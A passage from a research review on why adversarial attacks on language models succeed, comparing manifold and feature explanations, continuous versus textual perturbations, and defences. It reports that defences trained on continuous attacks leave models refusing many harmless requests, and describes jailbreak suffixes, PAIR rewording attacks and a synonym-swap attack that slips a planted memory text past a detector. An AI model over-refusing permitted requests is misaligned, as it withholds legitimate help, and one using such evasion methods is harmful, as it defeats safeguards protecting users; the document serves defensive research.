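| Qwen3-8B | 0.527 | 0.079 | 0.377 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.340 | 0.201 | 0.332 |

Refusals of harmless requests did not increase. In Qwen3-8B, a push in a random direction produced about a third of the reduction, so part of the effect probably comes from disturbing the attack in any way. The rest depends on the direction. Still, a push away from harmful content might reduce harmful replies however the attack worked, so the experiment does not show that suffixes succeed through these shifts.

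Scherbakov and colleagues also warn that a large projection may come from a nearby or correlated direction. The same problem occurs in the news example, where a story purely about sport has a technology score of 0.6. Someone who looked only at that score would wrongly conclude that the story involved technology.

### Rival or complement?

The features view is an alternative to the manifold view only if the two predict different failures. Natural texts activate some combinations of features often and others rarely. If the data manifold at a layer consists of the vectors that natural texts produce, an edit that activates an unusual combination may move the vector off the manifold, while one that strengthens a common feature within its usual range may keep it there.

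Stevinson and colleagues expect perturbations that exploit superposition to be off-manifold in general, because natural data do not activate features in the required combinations. If so, the two views are compatible. The dimpled manifold model places the decision boundary close to the data, and interference would determine which off-manifold directions reach it soonest. Gorton and Lewis's results with autoencoders provide some support. In the last stage of ResNet18, PGD raised the average number of active features from 126 to 351, which suggests an unusual combination of features, but a simpler one-step attack left the number almost unchanged, at 128.

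But an unusual combination at the input can look ordinary in a later layer. In the news example, the altered business story has the vector $(0.5,1.4)$. A real story with 11/15 of a unit of evidence for business and 5/6 of a unit for technology has the same vector, and its correct label is technology. The classifier cannot distinguish the two stories in this layer, so it labels the altered one technology too. The altered story's projection error is zero if the manifold contains the real story. Superposition has caused a failure that is on-manifold in the layer where the classifier makes its decision, even if no natural story mixes the three topics in the altered proportions.

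To separate the two views, one must therefore measure both the features and the distance from natural vectors in the same layer. One could collect many edits, including ones that do not fool the model, and look for cases where the two measurements lead to different predictions.

| Vector of the edited text | Prediction of the features view | Prediction of the manifold view |
|---|---|---|
| Close to natural vectors, with a feature for the wrong answer activated | Failure likely | Failure unlikely |
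| Far from natural vectors, with no such feature activated | Failure unlikely | Failure likely |

The edits should match in length, and the layer should come well before the output. In the final layer, the feature for the wrong answer is nearly the same thing as the wrong answer, so the results would support the features view even if it were false. Researchers should also choose the features before seeing which edits succeed.

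An intervention would provide stronger evidence than a correlation. One could remove the change in the chosen feature while keeping the vector equally far from natural ones, and separately move the vector back towards natural ones while keeping the feature's activation fixed. The feature is responsible if only the first change restores the correct answer, and the distance is responsible if only the second does. When the feature's direction points straight off the manifold, both changes undo the same displacement, and the two views describe the same failure in different terms.

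A small experiment by Stevinson and colleagues could serve as a starting point. They replaced a large vision transformer's activations at one layer with a sparse autoencoder's reconstruction, then let the remaining layers finish the classification. On images that had fooled the model every time, accuracy rose to only 1% or 2% at three earlier layers and to 11% at the last. Accuracy on unaltered images was 99% at the earlier layers and 86% at the last. The autoencoder's learned directions were therefore enough to carry the attack. But an autoencoder can combine its directions in ways that no natural image would, so the reconstructed vectors could still have been off-manifold.

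To finish the test, one would compare the combinations of active features with those in natural inputs. For language models, the suffixes that Ben-Tov and colleagues studied would be convenient to start with, since the markers are the same in every prompt and natural prompts provide vectors at the same positions. The autoencoder would need checking first, because Shi and colleagues describe work in which autoencoders whose directions had barely moved from random starting values scored nearly as well as fully trained ones on several standard evaluations.

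## Whether results on continuous perturbations hold for real text

Much of the evidence so far comes from continuous perturbations. The attacks that tested superposition added arbitrary vectors to images and toy inputs, and SMAAT trained BERT on vectors that need not match any text. Most displacements in embedding space correspond to no text edit, so a model may be fragile only in directions that no edit produces. It may also be stable within a small ball around a text's embedding but fail when a word swap moves the embedding far outside that ball.

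A guarantee carries over to text more easily than a failure does. A model that gives the right answer at every vector within some distance of a text's embedding also gives the right answer for every edited text within that distance. But if the model fails at one of those vectors, there may be no text near it.

### Returning to the nearest token

Nearest-token projection turns perturbed embeddings back into text. At each position $i$, it replaces the perturbed vector with the closest row of the embedding table:

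$$\hat t_i=\arg\min_{t\in V}\|x_i+\delta_i-E(t)\|_2.$$

Each token therefore has a cell around it, containing the vectors closer to it than to any other token. If the nearest other token is a distance $s$ away, every perturbation shorter than $s/2$ stays inside the cell, and projection undoes it. A longer perturbation may reach another cell, but projection then replaces it with the displacement to that cell's token, which usually has a different length and direction.

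In the toy model, suppose "good" and "fine" are the only words. Following the gradient from "good" to $(3,0.4,0.8)$ gave a predicted rise in loss of 1.0. That point is closer to "fine" than to "good", so projection gives "fine", with a predicted rise of 0.7. A perturbation half as long ends at $(2.5,0.7,0.4)$ and has a predicted rise of 0.5. That point is 0.71 from "good" and 1.05 from "fine", so projection returns "good" and the predicted rise drops to zero.

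In *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) applied this kind of projection to perturbations they use to stabilise a model while it learns a series of tasks. They perturbed the embeddings of Llama 3.2 3B with a single PGD step of total length at most 0.1, then found the nearest token at each position by cosine similarity. On all six tasks, from detecting anger in tweets to writing headlines, every perturbed vector mapped back to its original token.

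This is unsurprising because the perturbations were so small. The smallest gap in cosine similarity between the original token and its closest rival was about 0.07. If the perturbation hardly turned the vector, that rival had a cosine of about 0.93 with the original token, so two embeddings of length $r$ would be $0.38r$ apart. A perturbation would have to cover half that distance to change the token, but the average shift per token was between 0.0013 and 0.0075. The result would have been different only if the embeddings were extremely short.

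Small perturbations can still hurt a model's performance. In another of Liu and colleagues' experiments, PGD on the embeddings reduced an undefended model's average score from 53.2 to 32.3. If those perturbations were as small as the ones they projected, the model failed at points whose nearest text was the original input.

Optimised perturbations with no tight size limit can end up far from every token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* that projecting an optimised embedding onto a token often moves it far enough to lose its effect.

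### Matching an edit by its effect

Li, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *PerturbScore*, matched edits to continuous perturbations by their effect on the model instead of their position in embedding space. They assume that both kinds of change shift the model's output, and that stronger ones shift it more. They also assume that the output cannot change abruptly, so that a perturbation shorter than $\epsilon$ changes it by less than $K\epsilon$ for some constant $K$. Their last assumption is that every edit has a continuous perturbation with nearly the same effect, where the effect of changing text $S$ into $S'$ is

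$$\frac{\|f(S')-f(S)\|_2}{\|f(S')\|_2\,\|f(S)\|_2}$$

and $f$ is the model's vector of outputs.

To find the smallest matching perturbation, they raise the size limit from zero in steps of 0.01 and run PGD for up to 15 steps at each limit. The search stops when the perturbation's effect is within 0.005 of the edit's effect. If the effect overshoots by too much, they discard the pair.

They ran this search for a BERT classifier on film reviews and news items, with edits of up to 30 and 15 words respectively. Among the edits for which the search succeeded, a perturbation no longer than 0.2 matched 86–90% of the random ones and 52–55% of TextFooler's. Formento and colleagues argued that even one word swap moves the embeddings by more than 0.5. If so, the matching perturbation is much shorter than the displacement the edit causes. This makes sense, because PGD can choose the most damaging direction.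 The matched size therefore measures how much damage an edit does rather than how far it moves the input.

One of their examples shows why such a measure could be useful. BERT classified a report about Apple recalling laptop batteries as "Sci/Tech" with 100% confidence. After TextFooler changed five words, BERT classified it as "Business" with 81% confidence. After five random changes instead, the label was still "Sci/Tech", at 90%. Two automatic similarity scores were nearly the same for both altered versions (0.951 and 0.947 on one, 0.889 and 0.880 on the other).

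Li and colleagues then trained a second network to predict the matched size from the original text and the edit. They report rank correlations, which are converted here to the share of pairs of edits that two measures put in the same order. For TextFooler's edits to news items, the number of changed words agreed with the matched size on the order of about 75% of pairs, and the network's predictions agreed with it on about 91%.

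Predicting the size of an edit's effect does not show that the edit works like a continuous perturbation. The network may also have done better because it had seen the same texts in training. The team made several edits of each text and seems to have split the examples by edit, in which case most of the test texts also appeared in training. When they trained the network on random edits to news items and tested it on random edits to film reviews, it ordered about 74% of pairs correctly, no better than counting changed words.

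The discarded pairs are a problem for the last assumption. The search failed for 8% to 25% of edits, depending on the setting, with the highest rate for TextFooler's edits to news items. Li and colleagues call this a small proportion. Some searches may have failed because their steps were too coarse. But if a step of 0.01 can overshoot the target, the output is changing rather abruptly, which also casts doubt on the second assumption.

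A token edit and a continuous perturbation can change the output by the same amount but in different directions. Suppose a news classifier gives a story scores of 4 for technology, 1 for business and 1 for world news. An edit that changes the scores to $(2,3,1)$ and a perturbation that changes them to $(2,1,3)$ have effects of equal size by the formula above, but the first produces "business" and the second "world news". The two changes could also disturb entirely different features inside the network and still move the output by equal amounts. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a similar effect does not make the two kinds of perturbation equal in nature.

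### How much control a token gives

Fort (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Adversarial Attacks on Language Model Activations*, compared how much of a model's output an attacker can dictate through vectors and through tokens. In the vector experiments, he changed the embeddings of the first $a$ tokens of a context, with no limit on size, and tried to make the model continue with an exact sequence of $t$ randomly chosen tokens. The longest sequence that he could force half of the time grew in proportion to the number of tokens under his control:

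$$t_{\max}=\kappa a.$$

The multiplier $\kappa$ was 24 for a Pythia model with 70 million parameters and 128 for one with 1.4 billion. Controlling the vector at a single position was therefore enough to determine dozens of output tokens.

Replacing actual tokens in the 70-million-parameter model gave a multiplier of only about 0.12, so it took roughly eight input tokens to control one output token. Perturbing one vector gave about 200 times as much control as replacing one token.

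Fort explains the difference by counting bits. Each vector in this model has 512 numbers stored with 16 bits each, or 8,192 bits. Choosing one token from a vocabulary of 50,304 takes $\log_2 50{,}304$, or about 15.6 bits. A vector therefore gives the attacker about 525 times as many bits as a token, the same order of magnitude as the measured factor of 200. Controlling one bit of output took 21.7 bits of input when the attacker changed vectors and 8.3 when the attacker changed tokens, a factor of 2.6.

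He takes the rough agreement as support for a general explanation of adversarial examples. An image classifier has thousands of input coordinates but only ten or a thousand classes, so the regions belonging to different classes are likely to meet close to any given image. An attacker who wants $t$ exact tokens from a language model needs one specific outcome out of $|V|^t$. As $t$ grows, the possible outcomes eventually outnumber those the attacker can select with the input they control, and attacks stop working.

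The agreement depends heavily on counting 16 bits per number, the precision at which the computer stores them. Fort notes that the model probably does not use all of that precision. If only six bits per number mattered, the factor of 2.6 would disappear, and if only two did, the tokens would need about three times as many bits as the vectors. Fort also chose replacement tokens one position at a time without revisiting earlier choices, so a better search might get more control out of them. He made the comparison on only one small model.

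The result still gives a rough estimate of how many words an attacker would need to choose. A classifier with two equally likely answers produces one bit of output, which would take 8.3 bits of input to control. One freely chosen token provides more than that, but a choice between a word and five synonyms provides only 2.6 bits, so an attacker would need about four such words. This extrapolates a long way from random tokens in a tiny model, but it suggests why limiting attackers to near-synonyms makes attacks harder without preventing them. Counting bits does not show which words would work, or whether they exploit the same weaknesses as the vectors.

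### Defences trained on vectors

If continuous and textual attacks exploit the same weaknesses, training against one should protect against the other. Miyato and others trained text classifiers on perturbed word embeddings in 2017. FreeLB followed in 2019, and a main benefit was better accuracy on ordinary text. Results for classifiers under word-substitution attacks have varied widely. Formento and colleagues found almost no protection when they tested FreeLB++, while large gains have been reported for SMAAT.

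*Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on chat models with two to seven billion parameters. Its method, CAT, perturbs the embeddings of a harmful request in ten gradient steps to make a harmful answer more likely, then trains the model to refuse anyway. It also mixes in ordinary conversations to keep the model useful. A variant called CAPO replaces those conversations with a penalty for drifting from the original model. The advantage is speed, since one training example takes 20 passes through the model, compared with 2,570 for R2D2, an earlier method that trains on real adversarial suffixes.

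CAT and CAPO made the models considerably more robust to suffixes and to several attacks that reword the request. Phi-3-mini trained with CAPO resisted every attack in the main tests. Gemma became no more robust when fine-tuned in the same way but without the perturbations, so the perturbations are essential.

This much transfer is striking because the perturbations are so small. They move each token by at most 5–10% of the average embedding length, whereas a swap between words with a cosine of 0.8 moves a token by 63%. A 10% perturbation can leave a token's cell only if another token of similar length has a cosine above 0.98 with it, so nearly all of the training inputs would project back to the original request. A suffix also adds tokens, so the ball around the request does not contain the attacked prompt. The training probably makes refusal more robust in general, rather than teaching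 the model about particular regions of embedding space.

Training against continuous attacks may also just make the model refuse more. Xhonneux and colleagues noticed that their models and R2D2's often refused both harmful and harmless requests phrased as commands, like those in the training data, but complied when the same requests began with "Could you please". They also report a correlation of 0.99 between a model's loss under continuous attacks and its loss under optimised suffixes. Judging by the p-value of 0.0075, they calculated this from only about four models, all versions of Gemma.

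*MIXAT* (2025) tests the transfer more strictly, counting a request as broken if any one of several attacks succeeds. Its method starts from CAT but applies half of the perturbations to persuasive paraphrases of the harmful requests, so that the balls surround texts an attacker might write. The table gives the share of 40 harmful requests broken by this criterion.

| Training | Zephyr 7B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Qwen2.5 32B |
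|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100.0% | 90.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| CAT (perturbations only) | 67.5% | 82.5% | 92.5% | 82.5% |
| Paraphrases only | 77.5% | 70.0% | 85.0% | 100.0% |
| Perturbations and paraphrases, kept separate | 22.5% | 37.5% | – | – |
| MIXAT (perturbed paraphrases) | 15.0% | 25.0% | 15.0% | 7.5% |
| MIXAT with some suffixes | 7.5% | 15.0% | 5.0% | – |

Neither ingredient alone improves this measure much, because each leaves the model open to a different kind of attack. On Llama 3 8B, CAT reduced the success of optimised suffixes from 47.5% to 7.5%, but the success of PAIR, in which another language model keeps rewording the request, rose from 67.5% to 70.0%. Training on paraphrases alone reduced PAIR's success to 22.5% but left that of suffixes at 52.5%. Most of the improvement comes from including both ingredients in training, since even using them separately lowered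 Zephyr's worst-case figure to 22.5%. Applying the perturbations to the paraphrases lowered it slightly further, to 15.0%, a difference of three requests out of 40.

Adding real suffixes to the mix reduced the figures again but made training about eight times slower. Continuous perturbations evidently do not fully replace real attack examples, even for suffixes, where CAT already helped considerably.

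The two evaluations of CAT disagree on some points. Xhonneux and colleagues found that PAIR succeeded 10% of the time against Zephyr trained with CAT and 40% against R2D2. *MIXAT* reports the opposite ranking for the released versions of the same models, with 42.5% for CAT and 7.5% for R2D2. PAIR's success rate depends on which model does the rewording and how many attempts it gets, so the rate means little without those details.

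Some of the robustness comes with more refusals of harmless requests. On a set of 250 harmless questions chosen to trigger refusals, the original Llama 3 8B answered 98.0%. It answered 48.4% after CAT and 40.0% after MIXAT. A model that refuses more than half of these questions would resist some attacks even if it had learned nothing about them in training.

### Guarantees, and the difficulty of the search

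*MEMSAD* (Gowda, 2026) gives a formal guarantee against continuous evasion and then a textual attack that escapes it. An AI agent stores texts and later retrieves those whose embeddings are most similar to a query. An attacker who plants a malicious text needs its embedding to be close to likely queries so that the agent retrieves it. A detector flags new texts that are suspiciously close to past queries. Because retrieval and detection use the same similarity, any small continuous change that makes the text less suspicious also makes it less likely to be retrieved.

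Replacing words with synonyms nevertheless evaded the detector with almost no loss of retrieval. Gowda presents this as a limit on what guarantees in continuous space can achieve for text, but the difference between discrete words and continuous vectors may not be the main reason the attack worked. A text is retrieved if it is more similar to the query than its competitors are. If the detector's threshold is well above the competitors' similarity, a text can drop below the threshold and still rank first, and a continuous perturbation could do this just as well. The detector also averages the highest similarity with the mean similarity to all past queries, which weakens the link between detection and retrieval.

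The difficulty of the attacker's search may also protect a model, since the number of possible edits grows exponentially with the length of the text. Formally, the claim is that finding the best discrete evasion is NP-hard, so a method that solved every case efficiently would also solve a large family of problems for which no efficient method is known. Whether the problem is NP-hard depends on which parts of it the proof allows to vary.

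Suppose each swap adds a fixed gain to the attacker's score and uses a fixed part of a budget for changes in meaning. Choosing the best set of swaps is then the knapsack problem, which is NP-hard if the gains and budget use can be any numbers. But a fixed embedding table allows only a fixed list of swaps. If each swap's gain and budget use depend only on the two tokens involved, the totals depend only on how many times each swap is used. Trying every combination of counts takes time polynomial in the text's length, though the degree of the polynomial is extremely high. A hardness proof that requires new embeddings for each problem therefore does not apply to a real vocabulary.

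A different proof works with a fixed vocabulary, even one of two words. Each variable in a logical formula gets one position in the text, filled with "big" for true or "large" for false. The network has one unit per clause, which switches on when the clause is true. Some choice of words switches on every unit exactly when the formula can be satisfied, and deciding whether it can be is a standard NP-hard problem. However, the network has to grow with the formula. A single trained model with a maximum input length has a finite number of possible edits, so NP-hardness, which concerns how computation grows with problem size, doesn't apply to it.

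Even if finding the best edit is hard, that would be of limited use to a defender, because an attacker needs only an edit that works. TextFooler's simple word-by-word search finds such an edit for most of the film reviews that BERT classifies correctly.

### Measuring the transfer directly

Experiments could start from real edits and work back towards continuous perturbations. For an edit with displacement $\Delta$, one can feed the model points $x+\lambda\Delta$ between the original text ($\lambda=0$) and the edited text ($\lambda=1$) and measure how the output changes. If it changes steadily, tests with small perturbations in the same direction predict the edit's effect. These tests can be accurate near the original text and still miss that effect if the output stays the same until $\lambda$ is close to 1.

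One should also compare each edit with perturbations of the same length at the same positions, some along the gradient and some in random directions. The comparison should cover both the size and the direction of the change, in the output and at an intermediate layer, to avoid the ambiguity in PerturbScore. If gradient-based perturbations disturb the same features as successful edits, findings about one are likely to hold for the other.

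One could test defences by training copies of a model with training balls of different radii, from well inside a token's cell to beyond a typical word swap. After adjusting the copies until they all refuse the same share of harmless requests, one could attack them with kinds of rewording absent from training. A sharp improvement once the ball reaches other tokens would mean that the training has to cover real text to protect it. If the smallest balls work just as well, the protection must come from something less local, such as a stronger tendency to refuse harmful requests however they are worded.

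## Whether leaving the manifold is necessary or sufficient for failure

Leaving the data manifold is sufficient for failure if a model fails on every input far from the manifold, and necessary if the model never fails on an input close to it. One counterexample refutes either claim. The off-manifold conjecture says only that adversarial examples tend to leave the manifold, so testing it requires comparing failure rates on and off the manifold. Suppose that 80 of 100 edits that fool a model land far from the manifold, as do 720 of 900 harmless edits. The failure rate is then 10% both on and off the manifold, so distance from the manifold doesn't help predict which of these edits fool the model.

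### Random noise on the embeddings

Adding random noise to an embedding easily moves it off the manifold. If the manifold has dimension 48, the median Robinson and colleagues report for Mistral 7B's embeddings, about 99% of the noise's squared length is off the manifold.

In *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every coordinate of every token embedding, both in a question and in the model's worked answer. They used Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B. In their examples, the models' continuations stayed coherent and on task. In a puzzle about footballers who trade positions, Llama had wrongly written that Claire was now "left" midfielder. The noise lowered the probability of "left" from 77.3% to 69.6% and raised the probability of the correct word, "right", from 22.2% to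 29.5%. The probability of "At", which opens the answer's closing sentence, hardly changed (25.2% to 24.8%).

The evidence for coherence consists of worked examples, and the noise is weak. In a model with 4,096 coordinates per token, the noise moves each token by about $0.001\times\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.064. The examples therefore show that models can tolerate a short step off the surface, but they provide no evidence about a long one.

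The contrast between "left" and "At" is more informative. For small noise, the log probability of a word changes by roughly the gradient $g$ times the noise, so its variance is

$$\sigma^2\|g\|^2,$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the noise. Every embedding receives the same amount of noise, so distance from the manifold can't explain why one word is more sensitive than another. The gradient can. Sensitive words often mark the places where a model's reasoning goes wrong. In Llama's maths answers that contained a mistake, the 10% of sentences most sensitive to noise included the first wrong one 40% of the time. Choosing the sentences with the least probable words found it only 19% of the time.

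Wen and colleagues also shifted every coordinate by 0.0001 in the direction that made the model's answer less likely. This perturbation is a tenth as long as the noise, but a rough calculation suggests that it changes the answer's log probability about a hundred times as much. If the $D$ coordinates of the gradient $g$ are roughly normally distributed, the shift changes the log probability by about $0.0001\,\|g\|\sqrt{2D/\pi}$, compared with a typical $0.001\,\|g\|$ for noise. A text of 500 tokens has about two million coordinates, so the ratio is about 114. Both perturbations are almost entirely off-manifold, unless the gradient lines up with the manifold, but the shorter one does far more damage.

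GPT-2 may tolerate much stronger noise. *Proof-of-Machine-Learning-Inference* (2026) describes an experiment using noise with a standard deviation of 5% to 40% of an embedding scale. Accuracy on three multiple-choice tests fell by at most 0.67 percentage points, and the model predicted ordinary text almost as well as it did without noise. If the scale is the typical size of an embedding coordinate, the strongest noise moved each token's embedding by about 40% of its length, not far below the 63% for a swap between words with a cosine of 0.8. However, each multiple-choice test had only 100 questions, and text prediction suffered most at 20% noise rather than 40%, which is odd if the noise was strong enough to matter.

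Training can also change how much performance a model loses at a given distance. *Support Tokens, Stability Margins, and a New Foundation for Robust LLMs* (2026) compares an ordinary model with one trained to be more stable. The model trained for stability lost less performance both under random noise and when all the tokens moved in one shared random direction.

### Output change and embedding length

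The length of the input embedding may matter too. In *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave four models many versions of the instructions for questions from three test sets and measured how much the answers to each question varied. This variation correlated with the spread of the prompts' embeddings (0.619), the length of the input embedding (0.506) and the length of the final layer's vector (0.229). Squaring these correlations shows that each quantity on its own accounts for 38%, 26% and 5% of the variation, respectively.

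Wang and colleagues' theory predicts the link with vector length for a simplified model with linear attention. Such a model multiplies input vectors together, so the same displacement has more effect when the vectors are longer. For example, adding 0.1 to a number raises its square by 0.21 if the number is 1, but by 2.01 if it is 10. Most language models rescale vectors to a standard size before attention, which should weaken this effect. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rescaling partly explains the low correlation for the final layer.

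The correlations pool all four models, whose variation scores differ greatly. On one set of maths problems, the score was 0.475 for Llama 2 7B and 0.097 for Qwen3 8B. The models also differ in the typical length of their embeddings, so part of the correlation may reflect which model produced the answers. In this theory, the lengths of the displacement and the embedding both affect the output, and neither effect depends on a manifold.

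### Text that nobody would write

Noise vectors don't correspond to any text, so a test of sufficiency also needs real edits. Zhuo, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations*, inserted invisible characters after every character of grade-school maths problems. The text looks the same to a reader, but the tokeniser can no longer match whole words. In a separate test, they left the text unchanged and made every character its own token. The table compares their results with those of Zhu and colleagues, who made typos in 10% of the words of problems from the same collection.

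| Edit | Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token per character, text unchanged | Qwen3-32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| One token per character, text unchanged | Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |
| One invisible character after each character | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% |
| One invisible character after each character | Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 57.5% |
| Three invisible characters after each character | DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 70.6% |
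| Three invisible characters after each character | Qwen3-30B | 95.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong neighbouring key in 10% of words | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 51.8% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | Llama 3.1 8B | 69.8% | 42.0% |
| Two letters swapped in 10% of words | Qwen3.5-9B | 84.5% | 56.9% |

Leaving the set of natural token sequences is not sufficient for failure. DeepSeek-Reasoner solved 70.6% of the problems when three quarters of the characters were noise, which is very unlike natural text. Qwen3-30B failed almost completely on the same kind of input, so tolerance to noise depends heavily on the model.

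The results for Llama 3.1 8B also count against distance as the main cause. Giving every character its own token replaces nearly all of the original tokens, while letter swaps affect one word in ten. The first edit must move the input much farther, but it cost 13.2 percentage points and the swaps cost 27.8. (The two teams used different prompts, which is probably why the accuracy before editing differs.)

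Some letter swaps cause failures by changing the problem. Across the four models that Zhu and colleagues studied, swaps that changed a number turned a correct answer into a wrong one 77% of the time, compared with 33% for swaps that changed no number. For example, swapping the digits of 48 gives 84, which leaves the text natural but changes the problem's answer. A model that solves the new problem correctly is still marked wrong, though it has arguably made no error.

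Zhu and colleagues also tested whether the location of misspellings matters, using maths problems with an irrelevant sentence added. Accuracy fell by 21.0 points when they misspelled the part needed for the solution, and by 2.5 points when they misspelled an equally long irrelevant part. Both versions contain the same kind and amount of misspelling, so they should be about equally unlike natural text.

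Their comparison with scanning errors is more favourable to the manifold view. Llama 3.3 70B solved 95 of 100 clean problems and 79 after letter swaps in 10% of the words. It still solved 93 when 20% of the words contained imitated text-recognition mistakes, even though these broke the text into about three times as many odd fragments as the letter swaps did, by their measure. Zhu and colleagues explain that the fragments from scanning errors are more familiar to the model. If so, a text full of them may lie closer to the training data than a text with a few swapped letters. Alternatively, numbers may be easier to recover after scanning errors. A letter O in place of a zero is easy to undo, but there may be no way to tell from the sentence that 84 used to be 48.

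More noise can do less harm. When Zhuo and colleagues put a capital A after every character, Qwen3-30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, but it was higher when they put two. A single A often merged with the neighbouring letter into a different token. When they forced every character to be its own token, the anomaly disappeared.

Instructions also help. Without extended reasoning, Qwen3-30B solved 43.4% of problems when an invisible character was inserted after each character. Telling it to remove the noise raised this to 66.0%, and showing it one worked example raised it to 78.8%. The noisy problems had the same input embeddings in all three conditions, so the displacement of those embeddings alone cannot have determined the outcome. Defenders of the manifold view could reply that instructions placed before the problem change its contextual embeddings, perhaps moving them back towards those of natural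 text. Zhuo and colleagues did not measure whether this happened.

### The same text in different tokens

Retokenisation tests unusual token sequences more cleanly because it changes neither the wording nor the characters. "Probable" normally enters a model as one token, but a researcher can supply "prob" and "able" instead. Jain, Day and Can (2026), in *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, did this mainly with OLMo 2 7B, an open model with copies available from different stages of training.

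In tests on programming problems, retokenisation moved the last token's vector a long way early in training. As training continued, the average displacement shrank in every layer examined except the last, where it grew. The model had apparently learned to treat different tokenisations of a word as nearly the same, even though it normally sees only one of them.

The exception shows how much a distance depends on where one measures it. In this model, only a normalisation step separates the last layer from the one before, and that step divides each vector by its overall size. If the displacement shrinks from 10 to 8 during training while the vector's length shrinks from 100 to 50, the displacement falls when measured before normalisation but rises when measured after it, from 10% to 16% of the vector's length. The normalisation also multiplies each coordinate by a learned weight, which could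 have the same effect if the weights grow. A researcher could therefore report that training moves retokenised text closer to ordinary text or further from it, depending on whether they measured before or after this step.

The model usually still interpreted the task correctly after retokenisation, but it failed more often than with normal tokens. It also solved a few programming problems that it had not solved in repeated attempts with normal tokens. So an unusual token sequence can disturb the model's computation without making its results worse on every problem.

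### Whether internal change tracks output change

If distance from natural vectors causes failures, edits that change a model's internal vectors more should change its output more. *How Perturbations Propagate* compares six kinds of edit in four sizes of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models, using 300 passages from Wikipedia. The table gives the results for the smallest GPT-2 when the edits affected 30% of the text. The loss is the average negative log probability per token. The last column gives the edit distance between the continuations of the original and edited texts, divided by the length of the longer continuation.

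| Edit | Loss | Change in continuation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.92 | 0% |
| Random characters | 7.21 | 88% |
| Neighbouring keys | 7.19 | 80% |
| Random tokens | 8.57 | 58% |
| Random words | 7.38 | 57% |
| Synonyms | 5.43 | 42% |
| Shuffled tokens | 6.02 | 39% |

Random tokens raised the loss most, while random characters changed the continuation most. Which edit was more disruptive internally also depended on the measurement. Character edits and typos reduced the similarity of the hidden states most, but they lowered the estimated intrinsic dimension in the early layers. Random tokens increased the estimated dimension most.

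Some of the disagreement comes from the similarity measure, centred kernel alignment (CKA). It compares two matrices of vectors, one row per position, after subtracting each matrix's average vector:

$$\text{CKA}=\frac{\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2}{\|A^{\top}A\|_F\,\|B^{\top}B\|_F},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the centred matrices for the original and edited texts, and $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Inserting or splitting tokens shifts the rows, so a low value may reflect rows that no longer correspond. Random tokens and shuffling avoid this problem because they keep the number of tokens the same.

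CKA can also miss a departure from the manifold. If an edit pushed every vector the same distance in one direction perpendicular to the surface, subtracting the averages would remove the push, and CKA would be exactly 1. The TwoNN estimate of dimension would not change either, because moving all the points together preserves the distances between them. TwoNN may also miss small random departures. *Less is More* (2025) reports that local TwoNN estimates stayed stable when noise with a standard deviation of up to 0.01 displaced RoBERTa's final-layer vectors. Both measures describe how the vectors are arranged relative to one another, not how far they are from natural ones.

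Across the two model families, a larger change in intrinsic dimension also did not come with a larger rise in loss. Random tokens changed the intrinsic dimension more in GPT-2 than in Qwen2.5, but GPT-2's loss rose less, by about 0.86 at the 30% rate. The two families use different tokenisers, so their losses per token are not strictly comparable.

By every measure, gradient-chosen tokens disrupted GPT-2 more than random ones at the same positions (a loss of 11.03 against 8.52 at the 30% rate). But the test did not match the two kinds of swap for distance moved in embedding space, so the gradient-chosen tokens may have moved the input farther, or the same distance in a more harmful direction.

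To trace the damage, the study used activation patching. It took each attention head's output on the original text, copied it into the run on the edited text, one head at a time, and measured how much of the lost performance returned. Recovery was greater for heads that tend to copy, which means they raise the probability of the token they attend to. After adjusting for layer and the size of each head's weights, the rank correlation between copying and recovery of the loss was 0.73 for random tokens and 0.51 for shuffled ones. A plausible explanation is that copying heads pass on the wrong word, and patching them restores the right one. Passing on the wrong word would harm the output whether or not the vectors were off the manifold.

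### Likely text and perplexity

Testing necessity requires failures on inputs close to natural text. A common proxy for closeness is perplexity, calculated from the probability that a language model gives to each token after the ones before it:

$$\text{PPL}=\exp\Big(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log p(t_i\mid t_1,\dots,t_{i-1})\Big).$$

If the model gives every token a probability of 1/20, the perplexity is 20. Perplexity is low for ordinary prose and very high for a random string of tokens, so it easily separates readable text from gibberish.

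Perplexity is less reliable for finer distinctions. A chemical name or an unusual surname can raise the perplexity of natural text, and repeating one phrase many times can lower it, even though nobody would write that way. Because perplexity averages the loss over all tokens, it can also hide a short stretch of odd text. Suppose ordinary tokens have a loss of 3 and tokens in a gibberish suffix have a loss of 10. Adding 20 gibberish tokens to a 20-token request raises the perplexity from 20 to 665, but adding them to a 2,000-token document raises it only to 21.5.

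Heavier damage can even produce a better score. In *How Perturbations Propagate*, raising the share of random characters from 30% to 50% lowered GPT-2's loss from 7.21 to 6.73 (a drop in perplexity from about 1,360 to 840), although the continuations drifted farther from the original ones. The paper's definition of the loss leaves it unclear whether it covers the corrupted text or what follows it. If it covers the corrupted text, a likely reason for the drop is that garbled words break into many single-character tokens, which become easier to predict after a long run of them.

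Tokenisation causes a further problem. A model can give "probable" a high probability as one token and a low probability as "prob" followed by "able", even though the visible text is the same. Perplexity therefore measures how expected a token sequence is, rather than how natural the text is, and it does not show where the model's internal vectors lie relative to a surface.

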